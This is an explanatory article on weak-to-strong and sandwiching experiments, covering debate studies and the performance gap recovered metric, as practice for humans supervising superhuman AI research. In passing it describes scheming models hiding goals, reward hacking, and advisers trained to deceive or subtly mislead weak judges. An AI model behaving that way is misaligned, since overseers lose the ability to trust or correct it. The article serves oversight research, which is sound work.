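# Weak-to-strong and sandwiching experiments as practice for supervising superhuman research

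## What are these experiments, and what are they supposed to rehearse?

Weak-to-strong and sandwiching experiments are AI safety studies in which a less capable party supervises a more capable AI model. In a weak-to-strong experiment, a small language model's answers serve as training data for a larger one. In a sandwiching experiment, people who know little about a subject have to get reliable work out of a model that knows more about it than they do. Researchers use both as stand-ins for humans supervising AI that does research too advanced for them to check. Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues first tested it at the AI company Anthropic in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), and Burns, Izmailov and colleagues introduced the two-model version at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023).

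### The supervision problem

Much of the training that turns a language model into a usable assistant relies on human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated behaviour more frequent and poorly rated behaviour rarer. Burns and colleagues point out that this works well as long as the raters can tell good behaviour from bad. They give the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. A human rater cannot reliably judge whether the code does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, or whether the model answers questions about it honestly. Training on such ratings pushes the model towards whatever looks right to the rater.

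Research can go wrong in ways that are harder to see. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a hypothetical AI agent that has written ten papers about its own successor. Each paper offers evidence that the successor is not scheming, meaning that it is not strategically pursuing a hidden goal. Each may be sound on its own terms, but nobody has noticed that all ten assume the same framework for understanding how AI agents behave, so they all fail if that framework is wrong.

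Suppose, for illustration, that the human readers start at even odds that the successor is scheming, and that each paper, taken alone, halves those odds. Ten independent papers bring the odds down to 1 in 1,024, a probability of about 0.1%. But if there is a one-in-five chance that the papers' shared framework is wrong, in which case they carry no information and the odds stay even, the probability of scheming is about 10%. That is a hundred times higher, even though the readers missed no errors in any individual paper.

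Human scientists make this mistake too. Bowkis and colleagues think it will be worse with AI-written work, partly because training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss. Some of the remaining errors will also be unlike any a human colleague would make. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under test that it is being tested. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but here they might be corrected only after a developer has deployed a dangerous model. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), lists further ways for evaluation to fail: the AI's output may flatter the evaluator's biases, the AI may reward hack (raise the measured score without doing what the score was meant to measure), or the evaluator may have no idea what to think.

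Bowkis and colleagues sort research tasks by how well people can check them. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has a clear test of success. A fuzzy task has no such test, though people may still judge it well, as when they recognise a picture of a bus without being able to define exactly what makes it one. A hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, such as deciding what ten related papers jointly show, also lacks a clear test, and human judgement of it is systematically flawed. The main hope for these tasks is scalable oversight, which covers methods that help people judge AI work they could not judge unaided, for instance by having two AIs debate a claim or having one critique another's work. Jan Leike, who works on these methods at Anthropic, reported in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that his team had spent a good part of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. He also thinks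 that researchers can avoid part of the problem by making many areas of alignment research measurable.

AI agents already do research of this kind. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had agents work on ten such failures. They limit their claims to what public benchmarks and automated auditing tools can measure, and warn that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) predicts that the bottleneck could shift from producing ideas to evaluating them, and raises the possibility of an "alien science" that people can no longer verify.

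Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the volume of work will overwhelm reviewers before its difficulty does. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code, and the paper quotes an OpenAI researcher who now barely looks at raw code. Bodkin et al. know of no documented case of a leading lab using a scalable oversight protocol in production, so experiments are the main place to learn how such protocols behave.

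### Two stand-ins

Burns and colleagues put a small model, the weak supervisor, in the human's place. They first train it on ground truth, meaning answers known to be correct, for a task such as solving chess puzzles. Then they have it label new examples, making some mistakes, and train a much larger model, the strong student, on those labels. They also train the large model on ground truth and use the resulting score, the strong ceiling, as an estimate of the best it can do. The student could learn to copy its supervisor, errors included. If it does better than the supervisor instead, they call this weak-to-strong generalization. They measure it by the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap between the supervisor's score and the ceiling that the student closes. They have reason to expect some improvement because the large model has already picked up much of the relevant skill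 from its earlier training on text, so the labels only have to draw out an ability it has, which the field calls elicitation.

Sandwiching keeps the human supervisors but chooses people who know too little. In Bowman and colleagues' design, the model is more capable than a group of non-experts but less capable than a group of experts. The non-experts understand what the task demands but cannot do it, or check the model's work, without help. They may question the model, compare its answers, retrain it or set up a debate, but they may not consult experts or their writing. They stop when they are convinced that the model performs well. The experts then score the result against what the model achieves under their own careful supervision. The researchers can improve the method and repeat the cycle. They want a method that lets non-experts succeed on the first attempt without expert feedback, because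 nobody will be able to give that feedback on a model that outperforms every expert.

Some experiments mix the two designs. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) set up a sandwich in which a non-expert starts with a vague request, such as wanting a recipe-sharing platform, and has to steer a model towards a professional requirements document for the website. A language model played the non-expert in most of their trials, and another language model did most of the scoring, with some checks by people. They attribute supervisors' weakness to more than missing expertise, since users also often lack the time and attention to spell out what they want. This is close to the volume problem that Bodkin and colleagues describe.

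| | Weak-to-strong experiment | Sandwiching experiment | Supervising superhuman research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker party | A small model | Non-experts | The best human experts, with whatever tools they have |
| Stronger party | A large model | A model that knows more than the non-experts but less than the experts | AI that outperforms every expert |
| What the weaker party contributes | Labels | Questions, judgements or training feedback | Ratings, reviews, and decisions to accept or reject results |
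| Who can check the answer | The researchers | Experts, or researchers with an answer key | Possibly nobody |

A weak-to-strong experiment leaves the supervisor weak and relies on the student to generalise past the supervisor's errors, whereas sandwiching tries to improve the supervisor's judgement. Bowkis and colleagues name generalisation and scalable oversight as the two leading candidates for training agents on hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, so each design rehearses one of them. Their suggestions for further work include tests on tasks that a domain expert can supervise easily and a non-expert cannot, which is sandwiching, though they don't call it that.

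Both designs need someone who can check the answers, which is their plainest departure from the situation they stand for. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that researchers will have no ground truth for tasks humans cannot evaluate, but they use it in their experiments to measure results. They call any such departure a disanalogy and name others, including that small models may make different errors from people and that the knowledge in today's large models may be unusually easy to elicit.

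### Cotra's proposal

Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made her case when OpenAI's GPT-3 was the obvious model to experiment on. She suggested looking for "narrowly superhuman" models, meaning models that had the potential to outperform some sizeable group of people at a particular task, even if the best experts were still better. Researchers would then try to realise that potential using only the less able people as supervisors.

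Her main example was health advice. GPT-3's training text included so much about symptoms and remedies that the model seemed capable of giving better advice than a stranger on Reddit. By default, though, it produced the sort of text a random internet user might have written. The problem was how people who understand less about illness than the model could get its best advice, and how they would know when they had it. Bowman and colleagues later used the same case to explain sandwiching. A group of non-clinicians has to get a model to give only appropriate advice, without consulting clinicians or the medical literature. They can't just trust the model, because it has also memorised outdated and debunked research.

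Cotra wanted tasks with no automatic score. Her counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go better than any human. Go is a poor test of supervision because a computer can determine who won, and enough training on wins and losses draws out the program's full ability without a human judging any moves. Advice, summaries and stories can't be scored this way, so people have to judge them. Once a model can do better than people can recognise, their judgement limits how much of its ability training can draw out.

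Keeping the experts out of the training follows from the same concern. In Cotra's recipe, researchers first train a model with feedback from experts, then try to match its performance using only non-experts. Non-programmers might supervise a coding model, or people who speak only English might supervise translation into French. The expert-trained model is a benchmark, much like the strong ceiling in the later experiments of Burns and colleagues. Expertise can still enter indirectly. A researcher who knows French may adjust the procedure until the translations look right, or build tools for the participants that already contain the missing knowledge. Cotra asked that the procedure not rely on the researchers' understanding of the subject in a way that would fail elsewhere. In the discussion that followed, she agreed that the experts should be entirely absent from the training process and said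 she should have stressed this more. If the procedure uses their knowledge, a success shows only what was already clear, that people with expertise can supervise the model.

Cotra described this work as "a promising form of practice" for overseeing models more capable than nearly all humans in nearly all domains, provided that researchers aim for techniques that work across subjects and keep working as models grow. She argued partly from the way engineers usually make progress, by building prototypes and improving them. She also argued that if the same tools let people at several levels of skill reproduce the judgements of more skilled people in several subjects, there is no particular reason for the tools to stop working when a model goes from slightly worse than the best humans to slightly better. This assumption of continuity is reasonable for a small step, but it offers much less assurance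 about a model far beyond the best humans, and Cotra said she was very unsure what the work would look like past that point. She also conceded that her projects were not designed to expose a model that behaves well in training while hiding other aims.

### Three senses of rehearsal

"Practice" can mean several things here. Cotra hoped both to test long-term solutions and to build practical know-how, such as which judges to choose, how to train them and what questions to ask them. Bowman and colleagues likewise expect sandwiching to provide "evidence" and "experience". The distinction matters because an experiment can provide one without the other.

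Researchers can use an experiment to compare methods. For example, they can test whether debate or plain conversation brings non-experts closer to the expert verdict. The comparison is useful as long as the method that works better in the experiment also works better on the real task, even if the experiment differs from that task in other ways.

A forecast requires more, because it has to estimate how well supervision will work once nobody has the answers, including how often and how badly it will fail. Carlsmith treats weak-to-strong work as evidence for such a forecast. Suppose researchers can check physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They can train a model on level 1, test it on level 2, and use the result to estimate how well training on easier problems will carry over to level 3. He is more doubtful that oversight methods can work across a very large gap.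 He thinks a huge team of average crowd workers would be poorly placed to evaluate new work in string theory, even with AI debates and the problem split into small pieces. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) also forecasts from its experiments that ordinary human feedback could scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

An experiment can show that one supervision method works better than another without showing how well either will work on the real task. For example, debate might beat conversation on both exam questions and research papers, even though the share of correct verdicts drops from nine in ten on the questions to little better than chance on the papers. Conversely, if an experiment closely resembles the real task and every method in it fails, researchers can predict how those methods would perform but have none they can use.

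The remaining sense of "practice" is training for the researchers themselves. They might get better at noticing flawed work, distrusting a persuasive answer, or telling when a method has stopped helping. Neither a successful trial nor an accurate forecast guarantees this. In a weak-to-strong experiment, a small model rather than a person supervises the strong model by writing the labels, and a computer scores the result. The researchers learn a lot about training models, but they don't practise judging work that is beyond their own ability. People do practise this in sandwiching, though not necessarily the people who will need the skill. The participants in the study by Bowman and colleagues, for example, were ten workers hired through a data-labelling company.

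The researchers who run these studies also have access to the correct answers. Burns and colleagues report that they checked their methods against ground truth many times while improving them, although they held back their largest model and about half of the language tasks until later. This is sensible in a trial, but a person reviewing ten AI-written papers on whether the next model is scheming would have no such answers. Still, a researcher may learn a lot when a method fails, if an expert shows that an answer the researcher found convincing was wrong.

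## How well do non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do?

People who can question a more knowledgeable model often give better answers than they would alone. A supervisor needs to be able to tell when the model is wrong, and it is harder to show that people can do this. Researchers have tested both with exam questions, short stories and little-known science. The results depend a good deal on what makes the participants non-experts.

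### Chatting with a fixed model

Bowman and colleagues intend the full sandwiching cycle to end with a judgment about whether a kind of method is good enough and, if not, how often it fails and how harmful its failures are likely to be.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simpler experiment than the full design. Participants chatted with a fixed model that they could not retrain or inspect, and an answer key replaced the experts. Bowman and colleagues argue that success through conversation alone would be nearly as informative as success in the full design, because researchers could use the resulting answers to train the model. The researchers also showed participants the correct answer after each question. This helped participants learn which tactics worked, but it removed one of the hardest parts of supervision, deciding without an answer key when a method is reliable enough to use.

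Half of the participants worked on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions mostly from practice exams for school, university and professional students. One question asks what kind of covenant restricts how a buyer may divide up a farmer's land. The other half worked on QuALITY, which asks questions about short stories of around 5,000 words. Reading a story takes 15 to 30 minutes, so Bowman and colleagues allowed people only five minutes per question and gave the model the whole story. The model was a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters. Every question had four options, so guessing would score 25%.

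| | MMLU | QuALITY with a five-minute limit |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, votes pooled | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The "experts" on QuALITY are readers with no time limit. In the best prompting method, the model wrote 20 lines of reasoning for each question and a scoring model picked one. People working with the model scored about ten points higher than this method on both tasks, closing roughly two fifths of the gap to the experts. This gain is more credible because participants finished all the assisted questions before starting the unassisted ones, so any benefit from practice would have made it look smaller.

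These scores come from only four people per task, after Bowman and colleagues dropped one participant from each group of five. The two they dropped had scored 84% and 89% without help, well above the model, so they did not count as non-experts for this experiment. Dropping them preserved the sandwiching setup, but it also made it harder to observe cases where the model's help does nothing.

The participants developed some sensible habits. They learned to trust the model on facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Many asked for definitions before asking for an answer, so that a wrong answer wouldn't bias them. Some asked the model about each option as a separate true-or-false question and cleared the conversation in between, which exposed inconsistencies. With the stories, they asked for quotations and searched the text to check that they were real. Cotra hoped the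 experiments would build up this sort of know-how.

With the model's help, participants also became too confident. Their average confidence on MMLU rose from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. When Bowman and colleagues pooled the four participants' votes, the group reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 questions and got about 16 of them wrong. People sometimes accepted plausible but false claims because they knew too little about the subject to check them. That error rate would be too high for a reviewer's most confident judgements about whether a new model is safe to deploy.

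### Did they catch the model's mistakes?

A team can outscore its members without anyone checking anyone else's work. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) re-examined the MMLU conversations and found that participants were less likely to be right when they had sent the model more than one message. A replication showed the same pattern, but the QuALITY conversations did not. The researchers suspect that many participants answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the model said. The evidence is indirect, since participants probably also sent more messages about the questions they found hardest.

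Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of the questions, knows which ones those are, and guesses among four options on the rest. Alone, they score 55%. If they instead accept the model's answer whenever they don't know, and the model is right on 60% of those questions, they score 76%. Both figures are close to the MMLU results, and the person reaches them without examining any of the model's arguments. Their advantage over the model would shrink as models came to know more of what people know.

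Recchia and colleagues then chose questions on which the rule would not help. They gave 192 people two-option questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants scored 55% before talking to a model, barely better than guessing, and 71% afterwards. The model answered three of the four questions each person saw correctly, so people would have scored 75% by accepting every answer it gave.

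Participants did show some skill, moving towards the model's answer less when it was wrong than when it was right. In 72 cases, a participant ended up right although the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of those, the participant had drawn contradictory statements out of the model, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. In another 20, the model had argued for the correct answer instead of its original one. Looking for contradictions works well on a model that makes things up as it goes along, but it would not expose a model whose mistakes are consistent.

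More time did not solve the problem. In a second study, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they saw an answer from OpenAI's GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then aimed to spend about 20 minutes on web research. They scored 74%, or 73% if GPT-4 also suggested what to look up. Ten people who did the research without AI help also scored 73%. Research tended to make people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong.

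These studies suggest that overall accuracy is a poor measure of supervision. Accuracy on the questions that the model gets wrong would be more useful. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, half of the participants read the model's arguments for both options before the conversation. This helped them on the questions that the model got wrong, although it made no difference overall.

### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

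Debate takes this further by having two advisers argue for opposite answers and attack each other's claims. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested it in a variant of the sandwich, with skilled human debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, standing in for a powerful AI. The questions again came from QuALITY, cut down to two options, but this time only the debaters could read the story. They could quote short passages to the judge, which the software marked as genuine. After each round, the judge stated how likely each answer was and chose whether to stop or to continue for a small deduction from their score.

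For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser who had read the story. This adviser argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer half the time, and the judge did not know which. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with the single adviser. Judges in debates saw, on average, only 3.5% of the story.

The judges' mistakes help explain the difference. Single advisers who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the mistakes with a single adviser, the judge failed to get the crucial passage from an adviser who was hiding it. In a debate, the opponent can quote that passage. Mistakes in debates often happened because the honest debater overlooked good evidence, or because the judge stopped after one round, before either side could reply.

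With GPT-4 as the adviser, debate no longer helped, partly because GPT-4 was bad at defending false answers. Judges scored 78% with debate and 80% with a single adviser. Khan, Hughes and colleagues got a clearer result in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) by making the AI debaters more persuasive. At each turn, a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo, wrote 16 versions of its argument, and a scoring model chose the one most likely to persuade the judge. Human judges scored 88% with debate, 78% with a single adviser and 60% with only the question.

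Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were, using other models as judges. More persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, while more persuasive single advisers led to less accurate ones. If this pattern continues, debate should remain more reliable than plain conversation as models get better at arguing. Khan and colleagues point out that training had already pushed their debaters towards honesty, so the pattern may not hold for models that are less inclined to be honest.

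A serious objection to the single-adviser comparison is that its adviser is wrong half the time, so anyone who simply believes it will score 50%, while a real assistant is right much more often. GPT-4-Turbo answered 92.5% of such questions correctly when it could read the story. A person who just accepted the model's own answer would probably have beaten the judges who saw a debate. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published study in which an oversight method helped human judges do better than they did with a leading model arguing for the answer it preferred.

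The reply is that debate is meant for a supervisor who does not know whether the model is trustworthy. Michael and colleagues describe their single adviser as a worst case of training on human approval, in which the model has learned to sound right. A high average score offers little protection if the model misleads people on the few questions that matter most. The right comparison therefore depends on the danger. For ordinary mistakes, debate has to beat simply trusting the model, and no one has shown that it does with human judges. Simple trust is no longer a sensible alternative when the worry is deliberate deception, so in that case debate's ten-point advantage over a single adviser is relevant evidence.

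### When judges lack the knowledge

Hiding a story from an intelligent reader is an artificial way to create a non-expert. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) instead used people who didn't know the subject. Across their experiments, 507 people judged claims about ten scientific and technological developments that few members of the public have heard of, such as mirror life. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 served as the debaters and the single adviser.

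People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. With a single adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be chance. The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks because that group started below 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. Random guessing after the debate would have raised its accuracy by almost nine points, and its final accuracy was less than eight points above chance. Pooling several people's verdicts, giving more weight to the more confident ones, raised accuracy to 65.3%.

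All of these scores are far below the 84% and 88% in the story experiments. The comparison isn't exact, because Carro and colleagues recruited people online to judge one debate each, and their debaters had no verified quotations to show. The judges in the earlier studies had practised and could rely on passages they knew to be real. Still, the difference suggests that judges can make up for not seeing a text more easily than for lacking education in a subject.

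Other recent results with human judges are also mixed. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with differing prior beliefs assessed claims about COVID-19 more accurately with debate than with a single adviser. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), rhetorical devices such as jargon and padding moved verdicts an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

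### Sandwiches without people

Experiments with people are slow. Michael and colleagues spent about half a year collecting their debates, and the judges in the study by Khan and colleagues put in more than a thousand hours. Artificial sandwiching tries to avoid this delay by using a small model as the non-expert, or by handicapping a capable judge enough to count as one. Its proposers wanted to run experiments in an hour that would take a week with people, so that they could quickly discard the weaker methods and adapt the better ones for human use.

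One suggestion was to have a weak chess program consult a much stronger one that sometimes recommends a bad move. The weak program would have to improve without knowing which advice to trust. The bad moves are hard to choose. If they are random, the experiment only tests whether a program can learn from noisy data, a familiar machine learning problem. A more interesting adviser would be trained to lose subtly, by recommending moves that look fine to a weak player but that a strong player would recognize as disastrous.

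Some researchers had a different reservation, which was that a small model judging a debate over a multiple-choice question doesn't have to communicate what it wants. They were interested in sandwiching because it requires a person to do this with a model that is in some ways more capable. They preferred experiments in which the small model has a goal hidden from the large model and has to steer the large model towards it. Zhou and colleagues later did something close to this when they had a language model play a user with a vague idea for a website.

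Whether a model is a good substitute for a human judge seems to depend on the task. Khan and colleagues ran their story experiment with both models and people as judges. Model judges scored 76% with debate, 54% with a single adviser and 48% with only the question, while people scored 88%, 78% and 60%. The three methods ranked in the same order for both, so researchers who tested only model judges would still have picked the right method. The model scores would have been a poor basis for forecasting how people would do, since the single adviser added only 6 points for models but 18 for people.

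The five commercial models that Carro and colleagues used as judges were poor substitutes for non-experts, because they were already right about 85% to 93% of the time before reading any debate. Only one improved by more than chance could explain. Researchers still use models as judges. For instance, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests whether debate helps a weaker judge give better feedback for training a stronger model.

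### The missing upper slice

Sandwiching also needs experts who are better than the model, and they are getting harder to find. In 2022, estimated expert scores on MMLU and QuALITY were about 25 points above the model's best scores. By the time of the experiment by Khan and colleagues, people who could read the story were no longer clearly better than the model on QuALITY. GPT-4-Turbo scored 92.5% on QuALITY questions when it could read the story. People who could read it had scored 89% on a broader set of hard questions, and might have scored somewhat higher on the ones Khan and colleagues selected.

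In the 2023 slides *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman called for a harder benchmark and proposed GPQA. People with doctoral-level training in biology, physics or chemistry write its questions, and others in the same field can answer them. Scientists from other fields struggle to do so, even with a search engine and tens of minutes. GPT-4 with web search scored only 39% at the time, and Bowman expected that full demonstrations with AI debaters would have to wait for better models. Those models arrived quickly, and the leading ones have since matched or overtaken the experts on both GPQA and MMLU. Researchers therefore had only a short period in which models were capable enough to be worth supervising and experts could still check their answers.

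An answer key can partly replace the experts, as in the experiment by Bowman and colleagues. But someone has to write the key, which may be impossible for open-ended work. A very accurate model also makes few mistakes for supervisors to catch. A model that scores 95% makes five mistakes in 100 questions, compared with 41 for one that scores 59%, so researchers would need about eight times as many questions to observe the same number of mistakes. Participants who accepted every answer from the more accurate model would also look like excellent supervisors.

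The usual remedy is to make the supervisor weaker. A time limit turns ordinary readers into non-experts, and it is realistic in one respect, because people who review large amounts of AI-written research will also be short of time. But the readers of a QuALITY story could understand it with another half hour. They need the model to find things for them, and they can check a quotation with a quick search. When readers can't follow the reasoning in a paper, a quick search won't tell them whether it is sound.

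Withholding the text makes the judge more dependent on the model, much like someone whose AI has read thousands of papers they haven't. However, the judge lacks only information, and could follow the argument as well as anyone after reading the story. The method also relies on verified quotations. Khan and colleagues note that without them, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story. They add that a stronger model may draw on knowledge from its training that it can't easily cite.

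Researchers can also tell the model to defend a wrong answer, as they do with debaters and single advisers. This guarantees errors to study, however accurate the model is. But the model may know the right answer, so researchers learn less from the experiment about mistakes that neither the model nor its supervisor can recognise. In the case of the ten papers about scheming, a reviewer with every page and plenty of time and an entirely honest AI might both still miss the assumption that the papers share.

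## How much of a strong model's ability can a weak model's labels bring out?

Weak-to-strong experiments train a strong model, the student, on labels from a weaker supervisor, mistakes included, and measure how well the student performs. In the original 2023 experiments, students recovered from almost none to nearly all of the gap between the supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct labels, depending on the task and the training method. Later work has explained part of this variation and found conditions in which the student performs worse than its supervisor.

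### Three training runs

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. For each task, they split the training examples in half. They trained the weak supervisor on correct answers to the first half, then used it to label the second half for the strong student. To find the strong ceiling, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers. They tested all three models on new examples. On the language tasks the labels were probabilities, so the student could learn to distinguish an answer the supervisor rated 90% likely from one it rated only 55% likely. In chess, the student received only the move the supervisor rated most likely.

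The performance gap recovered is

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score)

Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 72%, and the ceiling is 80%. The student has closed 12 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, so PGR is 0.6. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that does worse has a negative PGR.

A student with a high PGR can still be unreliable. In this example it gets 28% of the questions wrong, and it would get 20% wrong even with a PGR of 1. The ratio also becomes erratic when the supervisor is almost as good as the ceiling. If the supervisor scores 80.0% and the ceiling is 80.1%, a student that scores 81.5% has a PGR of 15. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a PGR of 1,537.5%, or about 15, for a student that showed no gain over its supervisor on a different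 dataset of the same kind.

### Results on three kinds of task

| | Language tasks | Chess puzzles | ChatGPT reward modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model had to do | Answer yes-or-no questions from 22 datasets on ethics, common sense, sentiment and other subjects | Find the best next move | Predict which of two chatbot replies a person preferred |
| PGR with ordinary training | Above 0.2 even across the widest gaps, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 0.4 when the two models were close in size | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 |
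| Effect of a larger student | PGR rose | PGR fell | Little change |

Students did better than their supervisors in nearly every pairing. The results were weakest for reward modelling, the task closest to the way AI companies use human judgement. A reward model learns from people's comparisons to score an assistant's replies, and RLHF then trains the assistant to earn high scores. Burns and colleagues measured how well the reward model predicted people's preferences but did not train an assistant with it. Their results therefore don't show how much damage the remaining errors would do once training pushed an assistant to exploit them.

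The chess results also show that PGR can miss harm done by weak labels. Some students with very weak supervisors played worse than the same large model did with no puzzle training, so the labels had suppressed ability the model already had. PGR can't reveal this because it compares the student only with its supervisor and the ceiling, not with the model before puzzle training.

### What helped, and where it stopped helping

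Burns and colleagues got their largest improvement by making the student trust its own answers more. Ordinary training pulls the student's answer towards the supervisor's label. Their auxiliary confidence loss pulls it towards a mixture instead:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1

Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 30% chance of being true and the student gives it 80%. Ordinary training pulls the student down towards 30%. If α is 0.75, the highest value the researchers used, and the student's answer rounds up to 1, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 82.5%. Training then makes the student slightly more confident that the statement is true, despite the supervisor's lower estimate. The researchers started α at 0 and raised it over the first fifth of training, so the supervisor's labels had the most influence at the beginning.

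With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. A GPT-4 model supervised by a GPT-2-level model performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The method was slightly worse than ordinary training when the student was small, and Burns and colleagues report that it did not work on the ChatGPT preference data.

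The confidence loss strengthens the student's own answers whether they are right or wrong, so it helps only if the student is usually right when it disagrees with the supervisor. It also relied on each language task having equal numbers of true and false statements. The researchers had balanced the tasks this way, so they could set the rounding cut-off to count half of the student's answers as true. Nobody would know the right proportion for a new set of research claims. The researchers suggest estimating it from the supervisor's labels, but this would bring back some of the supervisor's errors.

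Bootstrapping splits a large gap between supervisor and student into smaller steps. A small model supervises a slightly larger one, which then labels new examples for a larger one still. Many plans for superhuman AI work the same way, with people aligning a model slightly more capable than they are and using it to help align the next. Burns and colleagues put two intermediate models between the weakest supervisor and the final student, with 50,000 new chess puzzles for each step. This improved PGR in chess, especially for the largest students, but helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all with reward modelling. Small steps are useful when a wider gap makes supervision less effective, and chess was the only one of the three tasks where PGR fell as the gap widened.

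For reward modelling, the researchers first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations and replies, to make it more familiar with the material before training it on labels. They did not show it which replies people had preferred. This added roughly 0.1 to 0.2 to PGR, even though they gave the ceiling model the same extra training. But some of the replies came from people or stronger models, so the text itself may have carried some information about what a good reply looks like.

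The researchers could raise PGR on this task further, to between 0.3 and 0.4, by also stopping training when the student's accuracy peaked. When the gap between the models was wide, accuracy often rose at first, then fell before the student had seen every example once, as it began to learn the supervisor's errors. But the researchers found the peak by checking the student against the correct answers, which they acknowledge is cheating.

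On the language tasks, cheating by using the correct answers to decide when to stop training gave a PGR 10 percentage points higher than using the supervisor's labels, and 15 points higher than training to the end. A supervisor without an answer key could not get those 10 points. The confidence loss cut the benefit of stopping by the correct answers to about 5 points.

Researchers can also discard labels that are likely to be wrong. Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the labels the supervisor was most confident about. This helped when the labels were very poor, at around 60% accuracy, but stopped helping once accuracy reached 70% to 80%. In a separate chess experiment, they trained models on correct answers to easy puzzles only. These models did well on the full range of puzzles, but did no better on the hardest ones than models without any puzzle training. This result is discouraging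 for the kind of extrapolation Carlsmith has in mind, from problems people can check to harder ones they can't, although it comes from only one game.

AI agents have since raised PGR to 0.97 in one version of the experiment, but Burns and colleagues found no method that worked on all three of their tasks. This makes it harder to use the experiments to compare methods. A researcher who tested only language tasks would have chosen the confidence loss, without learning that bootstrapping was the better choice for chess or what to do about reward modelling.

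### Why a student can beat its teacher

A student is less likely to copy a supervisor's mistake if copying it would make the student match the supervisor's correct labels less well. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) illustrates this with a crude supervisor that labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible".

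A supervisor that labels reviews by words such as "incredible" and "horrible" would mislabel a review that says it is incredible how rude the waiter was. A student that only counts words can learn this rule exactly, and then it does no better than the supervisor. A student that starts with a good representation of what sentences mean will treat this review much like other complaints about rude waiters, many of which are labelled correctly because they contain "horrible". To copy the supervisor's mistake, the student would have to get many of these similar reviews wrong as well. Lang and colleagues prove that students improve on their supervisors when wrongly labelled examples have enough correctly labelled neighbours and the student usually treats neighbours alike. They also found some evidence that these conditions hold in real data.

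Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turn this into a measurable quantity, the misfit. This is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and its supervisor's after training. For tasks where the model predicts a number, they prove that

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

The proof treats every possible set of predictions as a point in space, where the distance between two points is the square root of their average squared difference. The predictions that the student could learn form a region that contains the truth. The supervisor lies outside the region because it makes errors that the student can't reproduce. Training moves the student to the point in the region closest to the supervisor. If the region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, the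 lines from the student to the supervisor and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is then at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each of them.

For example, suppose the supervisor is 5 units from the truth and the nearest point the student can reach is 3 units from the supervisor. The supervisor's error is 25 and the misfit is 9, so the student's error is at most 25 − 9 = 16, which puts the student within 4 units of the truth.

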